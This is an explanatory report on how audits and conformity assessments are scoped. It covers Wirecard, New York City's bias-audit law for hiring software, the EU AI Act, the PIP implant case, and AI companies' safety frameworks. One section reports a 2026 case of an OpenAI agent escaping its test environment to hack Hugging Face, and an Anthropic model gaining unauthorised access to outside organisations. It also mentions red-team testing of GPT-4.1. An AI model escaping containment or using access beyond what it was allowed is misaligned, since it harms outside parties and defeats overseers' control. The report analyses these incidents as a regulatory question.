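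Wirecard's shareholders met the gap in court when they tried to bring a joint test case against EY. Deminor's *Bavarian Court Excludes EY from Wirecard Model Proceedings, Citing Jurisdictional Limits* reports that a Bavarian court excluded EY from the case, reasoning that an auditor gives its opinion to the company, which then passes it on to the public. Investors treat an audit opinion as information for the market, but on this reasoning the auditor does not give it to them directly. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice also ruled the test case inadmissible. That ruling is procedural and doesn't decide whether EY owes shareholders anything, and *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reports that investors' lawyers want to resume their separate lawsuits.

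Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that nobody can directly observe how much assurance an audit has produced, so auditors demonstrate their value by showing that they followed a procedure. This draws them towards whatever is easy to check and document. Organisations respond by producing more of the records that auditors like, and auditors of large organisations increasingly examine the control system instead of the activity it is supposed to control. When an audit fails, people blame the auditor and call for more audits, but few ask whether auditing can deliver what they want.

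Power's argument fits parts of the Wirecard case well. For the 2017 accounts, the Irish auditor tested sales only from the part of the business that did not depend on Al Alam. Wirecard's main control over its partners' figures was a set of quarterly meetings, which it documented in minutes with screenshots of the partners' own systems. An auditor testing that control would have found many documents but no independent evidence of any payment. But Power's argument doesn't explain the most important omission. The auditors did not ask the bank directly for the balances of the trustee accounts, although this is one of the simplest checks in auditing.

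## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

Unlike a listed company such as Wirecard, an employer in New York City that screens job applicants with software can often decide for itself that it doesn't need an auditor, even though a city law requires audits of such software. The city enacted the law, Local Law 144, in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

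An employer may use a tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

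### Which tools count

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, for instance by a recruiter.

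Whether New York City requires an audit depends on how the employer uses the tool as well as on what the tool does. Suppose two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, with 30% each for experience and a written test, so it needs an audit. The other weights all three equally and needs none, provided that it never uses the score to overrule the other factors. Only the first firm has to publish anything about the program, although an applicant to both would get the same score.

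An outsider can seldom see those weights, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the law. (European law also lets some AI providers classify their own systems.)

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 40% of men and 30% of women move forward, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. One of the city's worked examples has 2,571 applicants and 23 ratios.

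Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The two rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

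The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias. The software in that case automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit under Local Law 144 would not have included a ratio for age.

### Whose data goes in

Employers that use the same tool may pool their data and rely on one audit. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but that data can be any share of the pool. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine select 40% of each sex, and the tenth selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. In the pooled data, employers select 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.95. The tenth employer may post that figure, although its own ratio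 is 0.5.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They often could not tell how much of an employer's own data went into the audit on its website. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from HireVue, an interview software company, and these audits seemed to share some underlying results.

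If a tool's real use has produced too few records for a statistically meaningful audit, an auditor may use *test data*, which is any data other than those records. Some auditors used a random-number function to generate the applicants' scores. Random scores tend to be similar for every group whatever the tool does, so the audit reveals nothing about the tool. An auditor may also leave out some real data, such as particular time periods, if the summary discloses the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

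The auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose 150 of 10,000 applicants belong to one group, and the tool selects 10% of that group but 40% of the most selected group. The smaller group's impact ratio is 0.25, but the summary can omit it. The summary must still give the reason for the omission and the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio, though those who look only at the listed ratios will miss it.

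The city adopted the 2% rule because small groups give erratic results. In the city's example with 2,571 applicants, the only group with a ratio below 0.8 is Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But the rule uses a group's share of the total, even though whether its results are erratic depends mainly on how many people are in it.

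| Group | Applicants | Share of data | Impact ratio | May the auditor omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example above | 150 of 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.25 | Yes |
| Native American or Alaska Native women, city's first example | 17 of 2,571 | 0.7% | 0.79 | Yes |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, city's second example | 4 of 168 | 2.4% | 0.67 | No |

The rule thus keeps a ratio based on four people, which could easily be due to chance, and allows an auditor to drop one based on 150. If the tool had selected those 150 people at the same rate as the most selected group, it would have picked about 60 of them, give or take about six. It picked 15, which is too few for chance to explain. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, auditors used the 2% rule to omit 20% of the ratios, most of them for indigenous groups.

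A larger gap comes from applicants of unknown sex or race, whom the auditor has to count but leaves out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues found such applicants in 83% of audits, and in several they far outnumbered the known applicants. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assigned all the unknown applicants to each group in turn. Suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 known applicants, the top group's rate is 45%, and 50 applicants are unknown. The published ratio is 0.89. If all 50 belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 40/150, and the ratio would fall to 0.59.

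On that assumption, 70% of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.8. They concede that the assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

### A result without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. A tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as the employer publishes the figure, so readers have to decide whether it is acceptable. Many use the *four-fifths rule*, under which US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This rule of thumb doesn't settle whether an employer with a ratio above or below 0.8 has broken the law.

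By that measure, the published results look good or bad depending on whether one counts ratios or audits. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Gerchick and colleagues, with a larger and later sample, found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These findings are closer than they look, because if each audit has 23 ratios and each ratio has an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, the rate in the first sample, about 40% of audits will contain at least one.

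Some vendors and auditors gave verdicts on the tools, though the law does not call for them. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

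### Null compliance

In late 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students pose as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

About 95% of the employers had no audit on their sites, but the researchers reject the inference that all of them were breaking the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have chosen not to post an unfavourable audit. The researchers use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One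 employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices employers emailed. Neither limit affects the main point, because a larger search would not have shown why an audit was missing either.

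Employers have a reason to stay out of the law's scope. A published ratio below 0.8 could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant bring a case, which might cost far more than the city's fines of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues may therefore have found few low ratios because employers chose which audits to publish.

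They recommend defining the law's scope by the software's purpose, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both firms in the CV example would then need an audit. One advantage of the current definition is that it encourages employers to rely less on the software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found others doing the same. Whether applicants benefit depends on how biased the human reviewers are, which no audit measures.

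### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city relied on complaints and received only two about these tools in that period, according to Hoodline (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls by the Comptroller's staff to the city's 311 hotline never reached the right department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

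Better call handling would not have produced many more complaints. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department invites people to report an employer that used a covered tool without an audit, but applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gave to a score.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The companies and the law were the same, so the difference points to poor execution by the department, although nobody has confirmed all 17.

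The review's scope was also limited to companies that had published audits. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 names came from lists of such companies compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. A company that had decided the law did not apply to it would not have been on the lists, so even a perfect review of the 32 would have missed it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and benefits if more employers need them.

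The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better training and closer reviews of audits. Among other things, it declined to study why complaints were so rare and to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. That process would have widened the scope of enforcement, while most of the changes the department accepted will improve work within the existing scope. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the law does allow such investigations.

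Enforcement may become stricter. In 2026 the department got more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who once led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill reported in May would create an office in the department to handle complaints about AI. Employers would still decide the scope under both measures.

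### The HireVue audit

Before Local Law 144 existed, HireVue commissioned a bias audit from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) lists the scope as HireVue's pre-built assessments for early-career and campus hires. In January 2021, HireVue announced that the audit had found its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" (HireVue, 2021). HireVue's name appears in square brackets in the announcement's quotation, which shows that the company inserted it. Someone who read only that sentence would think it applied to every assessment HireVue sold.

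An article on Low's blog (2021) accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. Critics already distrusted the company because it had used facial analysis to assess candidates in video interviews. HireVue said it was dropping the practice, but the article pointed out that existing assessments would keep it until they came up for review. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) asked whether such audits were reducing bias or were "simply good PR".

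In HireVue's defence, the next sentence of its announcement did disclose that ORCAA had audited an early-career assessment, "as a representative use case". HireVue was among the first companies to hire an outside auditor for bias, and it told HR Brew (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022) that it had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust. In April 2021 it released a second audit, in which Landers Workforce Science examined how the company applied organisational psychology and found no weaknesses that critically undermined its approach.

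The disagreement is about the word "representative". If HireVue's other assessments used similar questions, data and methods, the result for one would be some evidence about the rest. But an audit of one assessment can't establish that it resembles the others. An assessment for experienced managers, for example, would have different applicants and might reward different answers. The audit therefore left open whether HireVue's other assessments were biased. The critics were right that the headline claim went beyond the evidence, though "misrepresents" is harsh, since HireVue stated the limit in its next sentence.

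The audit also raised the possibility that HireVue's data was already skewed by who was willing to take part, which selection rates can't capture. Some groups may be less comfortable than others with an interview by software, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). ORCAA recommended explaining the process better to candidates. Audits under Local Law 144 can have the same gap. The city's rule counts people as candidates only once they have submitted everything the employer requires, so someone who gives up halfway through a video interview may not appear in any selection rate.

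## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

In New York, the employer that uses hiring software largely decides whether the city's audit law applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, the seller has much of that power, because many of its duties depend on the purpose it writes down for its product. The Act calls the seller the *provider* and the employer the *deployer*. It came into force in August 2024 and has demanding rules for *high-risk* systems. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before it puts such a system on the market.

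Software that ranks job applicants is on the high-risk list, but its provider does not yet have to complete a conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) postponed the rules, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
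| Uses on the Act's list, including hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it stays exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and according to the amendments, one unit is enough to qualify. A provider that lawfully sells its first copy of a ranking program on 1 December 2027 could keep selling the same version for years without a conformity assessment, while a rival that launches an identical program the next day would need one. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030.

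### The purpose the provider writes down

Article 3(12) of the Act defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material counts, a provider can't safely state a narrow purpose in the manual and a broader one in a brochure. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the high-risk rules make providers responsible for describing the intended purpose clearly and unambiguously, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

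The description then determines much of the testing. Article 10 requires training and test data to suit the system's intended purpose and the people it will be used on. Article 9 requires the provider to set measures and thresholds suited to that purpose in advance and to test the system against them. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on differences between groups.

Suppose a program agrees with experienced recruiters about 90% of recent graduates but only 60% of people returning from a career break, and the provider has set a threshold of 85%. If the intended purpose is graduate recruitment, the provider tests the program on graduates and it passes. If the purpose is recruitment for all vacancies, and a fifth of applicants are returning from a break and the rest are recent graduates, the program agrees with recruiters about 84% of applicants overall (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%) and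 fails.

Article 9 limits this freedom, because the provider must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider can easily foresee that an employer could buy a tool meant for graduate hiring and use it for every vacancy. But the provider might address that risk with a warning in the instructions, which the employer would then have to follow and the applicants would probably never see.

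### The high-risk list and the way off it

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk systems, including those intended for recruitment, for instance to filter applications or evaluate candidates. A general chatbot whose provider never mentions hiring is not on the list, even if a recruiter pastes CVs into it and asks for a ranking. Under Article 25, an employer that gives the chatbot this new purpose becomes its provider and takes on the duty to assess it.

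The 2026 amendments require the original provider to help in such a case by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could therefore leave the employer responsible for an assessment that it lacks the information to do.

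A provider may still conclude that its product is not high-risk even though it is on the list. Article 6(3), set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions. The hiring examples here are invented.

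| Condition in Article 6(3) | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Corrects the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review | Flags a score that departs from a manager's usual marking |
| Performs a task that prepares for an assessment | Translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

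This exemption almost certainly does not cover the applicant-ranking program, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and ranking applicants does this. The EU requirement is therefore harder to avoid than New York's, because the program profiles applicants no matter how much weight an employer gives the score.

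A provider might instead sell the part that reads CVs as a separate product and claim the exemption for it. The law firm Freshfields reports that, under the draft guidelines, a component can qualify only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. A CV reader whose output is used in the ranking would probably fail that test.

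Nobody has to approve a provider's claim to the exemption. The provider documents its reasoning, registers the system in an EU database and hands over the documentation if a national authority asks. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement, but the entry no longer includes the list of countries where the system is on sale or the short summary of why the provider considers it exempt. The public can still see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks the system meets it.

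Even with a shortened register, outsiders can learn more about exemptions than they can in New York. However, a provider that decides its product was never on the list doesn't have to register anything. Authorities can reclassify a system they think a provider has wrongly exempted, and fine the provider if it claimed the exemption to escape the rules, but they first need a reason to investigate.

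The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on these questions by 2 February 2026. The Commission issued a draft on 19 May, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* reports that it planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

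### Providers that check their own work

Article 43 sets out two procedures for listed systems. In *internal control*, the provider does the assessment itself. In the other, an organisation designated by a national authority, called a *notified body*, examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Internal control is the only procedure for every listed use except biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces, so the provider of a hiring program must use it. Providers of biometric systems may choose internal control if they have applied the official technical standards, and otherwise need a notified body.

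Annex VI sets out three steps for internal control. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. Second, it examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system complies. Third, it checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements.

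Buyers could easily take the CE marking to mean more than it does. The letters are the same whether a notified body has approved the program or only its maker has examined it. The visible difference is the notified body's identification number, which most buyers wouldn't know to look for.

Lawmakers let providers assess their own systems because certifiers had little experience of AI outside regulated products. They intended this as a starting point, and the Commission can extend outside assessment to other listed uses. A provider that signs a false declaration risks a fine, and authorities can demand its documentation and test the system. The EU's assessment is much wider than New York's, which requires an independent person to calculate a few ratios. It covers data, human oversight, accuracy and security, but the provider, which has the most to gain from a pass, can carry it out itself.

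### When an update needs a new assessment

A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance, or one that alters the intended purpose. The provider can therefore keep later changes from counting as substantial by writing a purpose broad enough to include them or by describing them in the original assessment.

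Article 43 explicitly provides for the second option for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Suppose the plan for a ranking program allows each monthly update to lower the impact ratio for women by up to 0.02 from the month before. Ten updates could take the ratio from 0.95 to 0.75 without a new assessment. If the plan instead limited the total drop to 0.02 from the version originally assessed, the ratio could not fall below 0.93.

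The provider would still have to monitor the program, and a planned change does not excuse a breach of the Act's other requirements. Advance planning is useful because few providers could repeat a full assessment for every update. But like the changed product rule for aircraft, the rule works badly if reviewers look at each small change and nobody considers their combined effect.

An employer that makes a substantial modification, perhaps by retraining the program on its own hiring decisions, becomes the provider and has to assess the modified program.

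### The PIP breast implants

Requiring a notified body doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the product. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, as the notified body to assess its quality system. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted that he had told staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French authorities discovered the silicone in 2010.

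Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. The directive then in force allowed these checks but did not require them as a routine. However, the court also held that when a body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take every step necessary to meet its obligations, because a body free to ignore such evidence could not do its job.

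The evidence was in places where TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to look. If Schmitt was right about the invoices, TÜV Rheinland would have had to act once it read them, but it didn't have to read them unless something else gave it cause for suspicion. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* said that the judgment raised more questions than it answered.

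The court also held that notified bodies do this work to protect the end users of devices, but it left national law to decide when patients could claim compensation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017). Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017, but in 2020 the Federal Court of Justice accepted in another PIP case that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients.

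In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The French courts thus showed that a body without a general duty to inspect could still breach its duty of care.

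Lawmakers changed the assessment itself through the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017 and applied since May 2021. It requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or of items from the production line. For the riskiest devices, including breast implants, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material a manufacturer buys match the number of devices it makes. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of silicone in each needs 30 tonnes of approved silicone. An inspector who finds invoices for only eight tonnes has reason to ask what else went into the implants.

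The PIP case was mainly a failure of audit scope if TÜV Rheinland's duties were as limited as the EU court described. An equally competent inspector who also had to compare purchases with production would probably have found the fraud. The French finding of negligence suggests that TÜV Rheinland also did poor work within its existing duties.

Where the AI Act requires a notified body, that body must periodically audit the provider's quality system and may run further tests, but it doesn't have to make unannounced visits. The Act doesn't require any outside body to assess hiring software. A provider's procedures may require a bias test before every release, but no one can tell whether the version on sale is the one the provider tested without examining it.

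### Research and testing before release

These duties begin only when a product reaches the market or enters service. Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* defines *putting into service* as supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose. Article 2 contains two exclusions for work done before then. One, Article 2(6), excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A hiring program does not qualify, because its maker intends to sell it.

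Article 2(8) matters more to companies. It excludes from the Act any research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Those activities must still follow other EU law that applies to them, and the exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions".

The maker of the ranking program can therefore train it on old applications and test it in its own offices without meeting the Act's requirements. Trying the program on people applying for real jobs is real-world testing, for which Article 60 requires, among other things, a plan that the authorities have approved, the applicants' informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the program's output.

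The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Researchers need to build and study systems that are not yet fit for sale, and requiring compliance from the first experiment would stop much of that work. The exclusion rests on the assumption that a system under test can't harm people outside the laboratory.

### The 2026 dispute over escaped agents

That assumption failed in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The relevant rules are the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models, which are separate from its rules for high-risk systems. A code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. The exclusion in Article 2(8) applies to both sets of rules. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*,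 published by the European Commission, includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said publicly that the Commission's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its independent experts about loss-of-control incidents, according to its *AI scientific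 panel* page.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying that lawmakers had never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an escaped agent into service. The definition of putting into service supports his view, because nobody supplied the agents to a customer or intended them to break into other companies' systems.

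The sentence about real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission either. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A developer whose agent breaks out of a simulation was not running that kind of trial, even though the agent reached the real world.

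An unnamed Commission official made a different argument to Euronews, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compared the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good reason to regulate containment, but it doesn't show that the Act already does so. The exclusion ends when a company places a model on the market, not when an accident affects the market.

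A second argument for the Commission seems stronger. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under Article 55, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were outside the law. The Commission could then treat the escape as evidence of a poor risk assessment, without claiming that the test itself was a release.

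The companies could answer that this duty begins only once a model is on the market, when the developer must look back at how it built the model. Under that reading, the word "development" still has a meaning, but a model that has never gone on sale creates no duty. The companies could add that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The outcome might therefore depend largely on whether the Commission can tie the failure to models that each company already sold in the EU, which is unclear from the published reports.

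On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A regulation on how the Commission opens such proceedings and hears the companies' objections has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. A breach could cost a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales.

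If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will not cover a model's most dangerous tests until the developer decides to release the model. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply, but they mostly deal with a break-in after it has happened and don't require anyone to assess the test environment beforehand.

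## Deciding which AI models must be assessed

The EU AI Act excludes most of a developer's testing before release. Even after release, a developer can exempt a model from assessment through the definitions in its own safety policy. Twelve companies published such policies, usually called *frameworks*, after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, the levels at which it will add safeguards and the releases the rules cover. The company writes and interprets these definitions, and can change them.

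### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a *system card*, the report on safety tests that it had published with many earlier models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", meaning that it was not among the most capable. The next day, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI could keep that promise and still publish nothing about GPT-4.1, because it decides which of its models count as frontier.

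CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reports that OpenAI pointed to two passages when asked about its policy. In a 2023 blog post, OpenAI said it would prioritise testing only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its new framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers any deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks an earlier report on safeguards does not address.

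The 2023 rule depends on what rivals have released. Suppose a company last tested a model that scored 50 on a measure of dangerous ability. Rivals then release models that score 60, 70 and 80, and the company follows each with a model that scores two points lower. None of its models is ahead of the industry, so it tests none of them, even though the last scores 28 points higher than any model it has assessed. The 2025 rule avoids this problem, but the company has to guess the result of a test to decide whether to run it. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's own leaders, decides.

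SplxAI, a company that tests AI security, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases with a financial-advice chatbot. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Results improved after SplxAI spent four to five hours rewriting the instructions for the new model, but one of its researchers expected many businesses to reuse their old instructions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether such models need testing, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had "backed off this previous commitment".

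A full assessment under the framework would probably not have caught what SplxAI found. OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nobody has shown that GPT-4.1 came near that level, and excluding it from assessment left open whether it did.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT. In May 2026 it published the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which includes tests on jailbreaks and health questions. OpenAI therefore does report on some harms below the framework's threshold, but one system card doesn't show that it is now required to.

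### Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it both an "experimental version" and "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". Google did not publish a *model card*, its equivalent of a system card, although it and other companies had promised in 2024 to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

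Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In the card, Google said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was "generally available". Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

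If Google's account is right, the label delayed publication of the results but not the testing. Google decides when to remove the label, but people can misuse a model as soon as they have access to it. Google had even started charging developers for a preview version while the experimental one remained free (Google, *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

The newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and said it broke promises to the US government. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called the six-page card "meager". Google said any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The commitment to "publicly report" set no deadline, so a late report arguably keeps it, but is little use to someone deciding on release day whether to adopt the model.

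Google published the full technical report in June 2025, when it made the model generally available. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers still accused the company of a breach of trust in an open letter in August.

### Which insiders Anthropic had to stop

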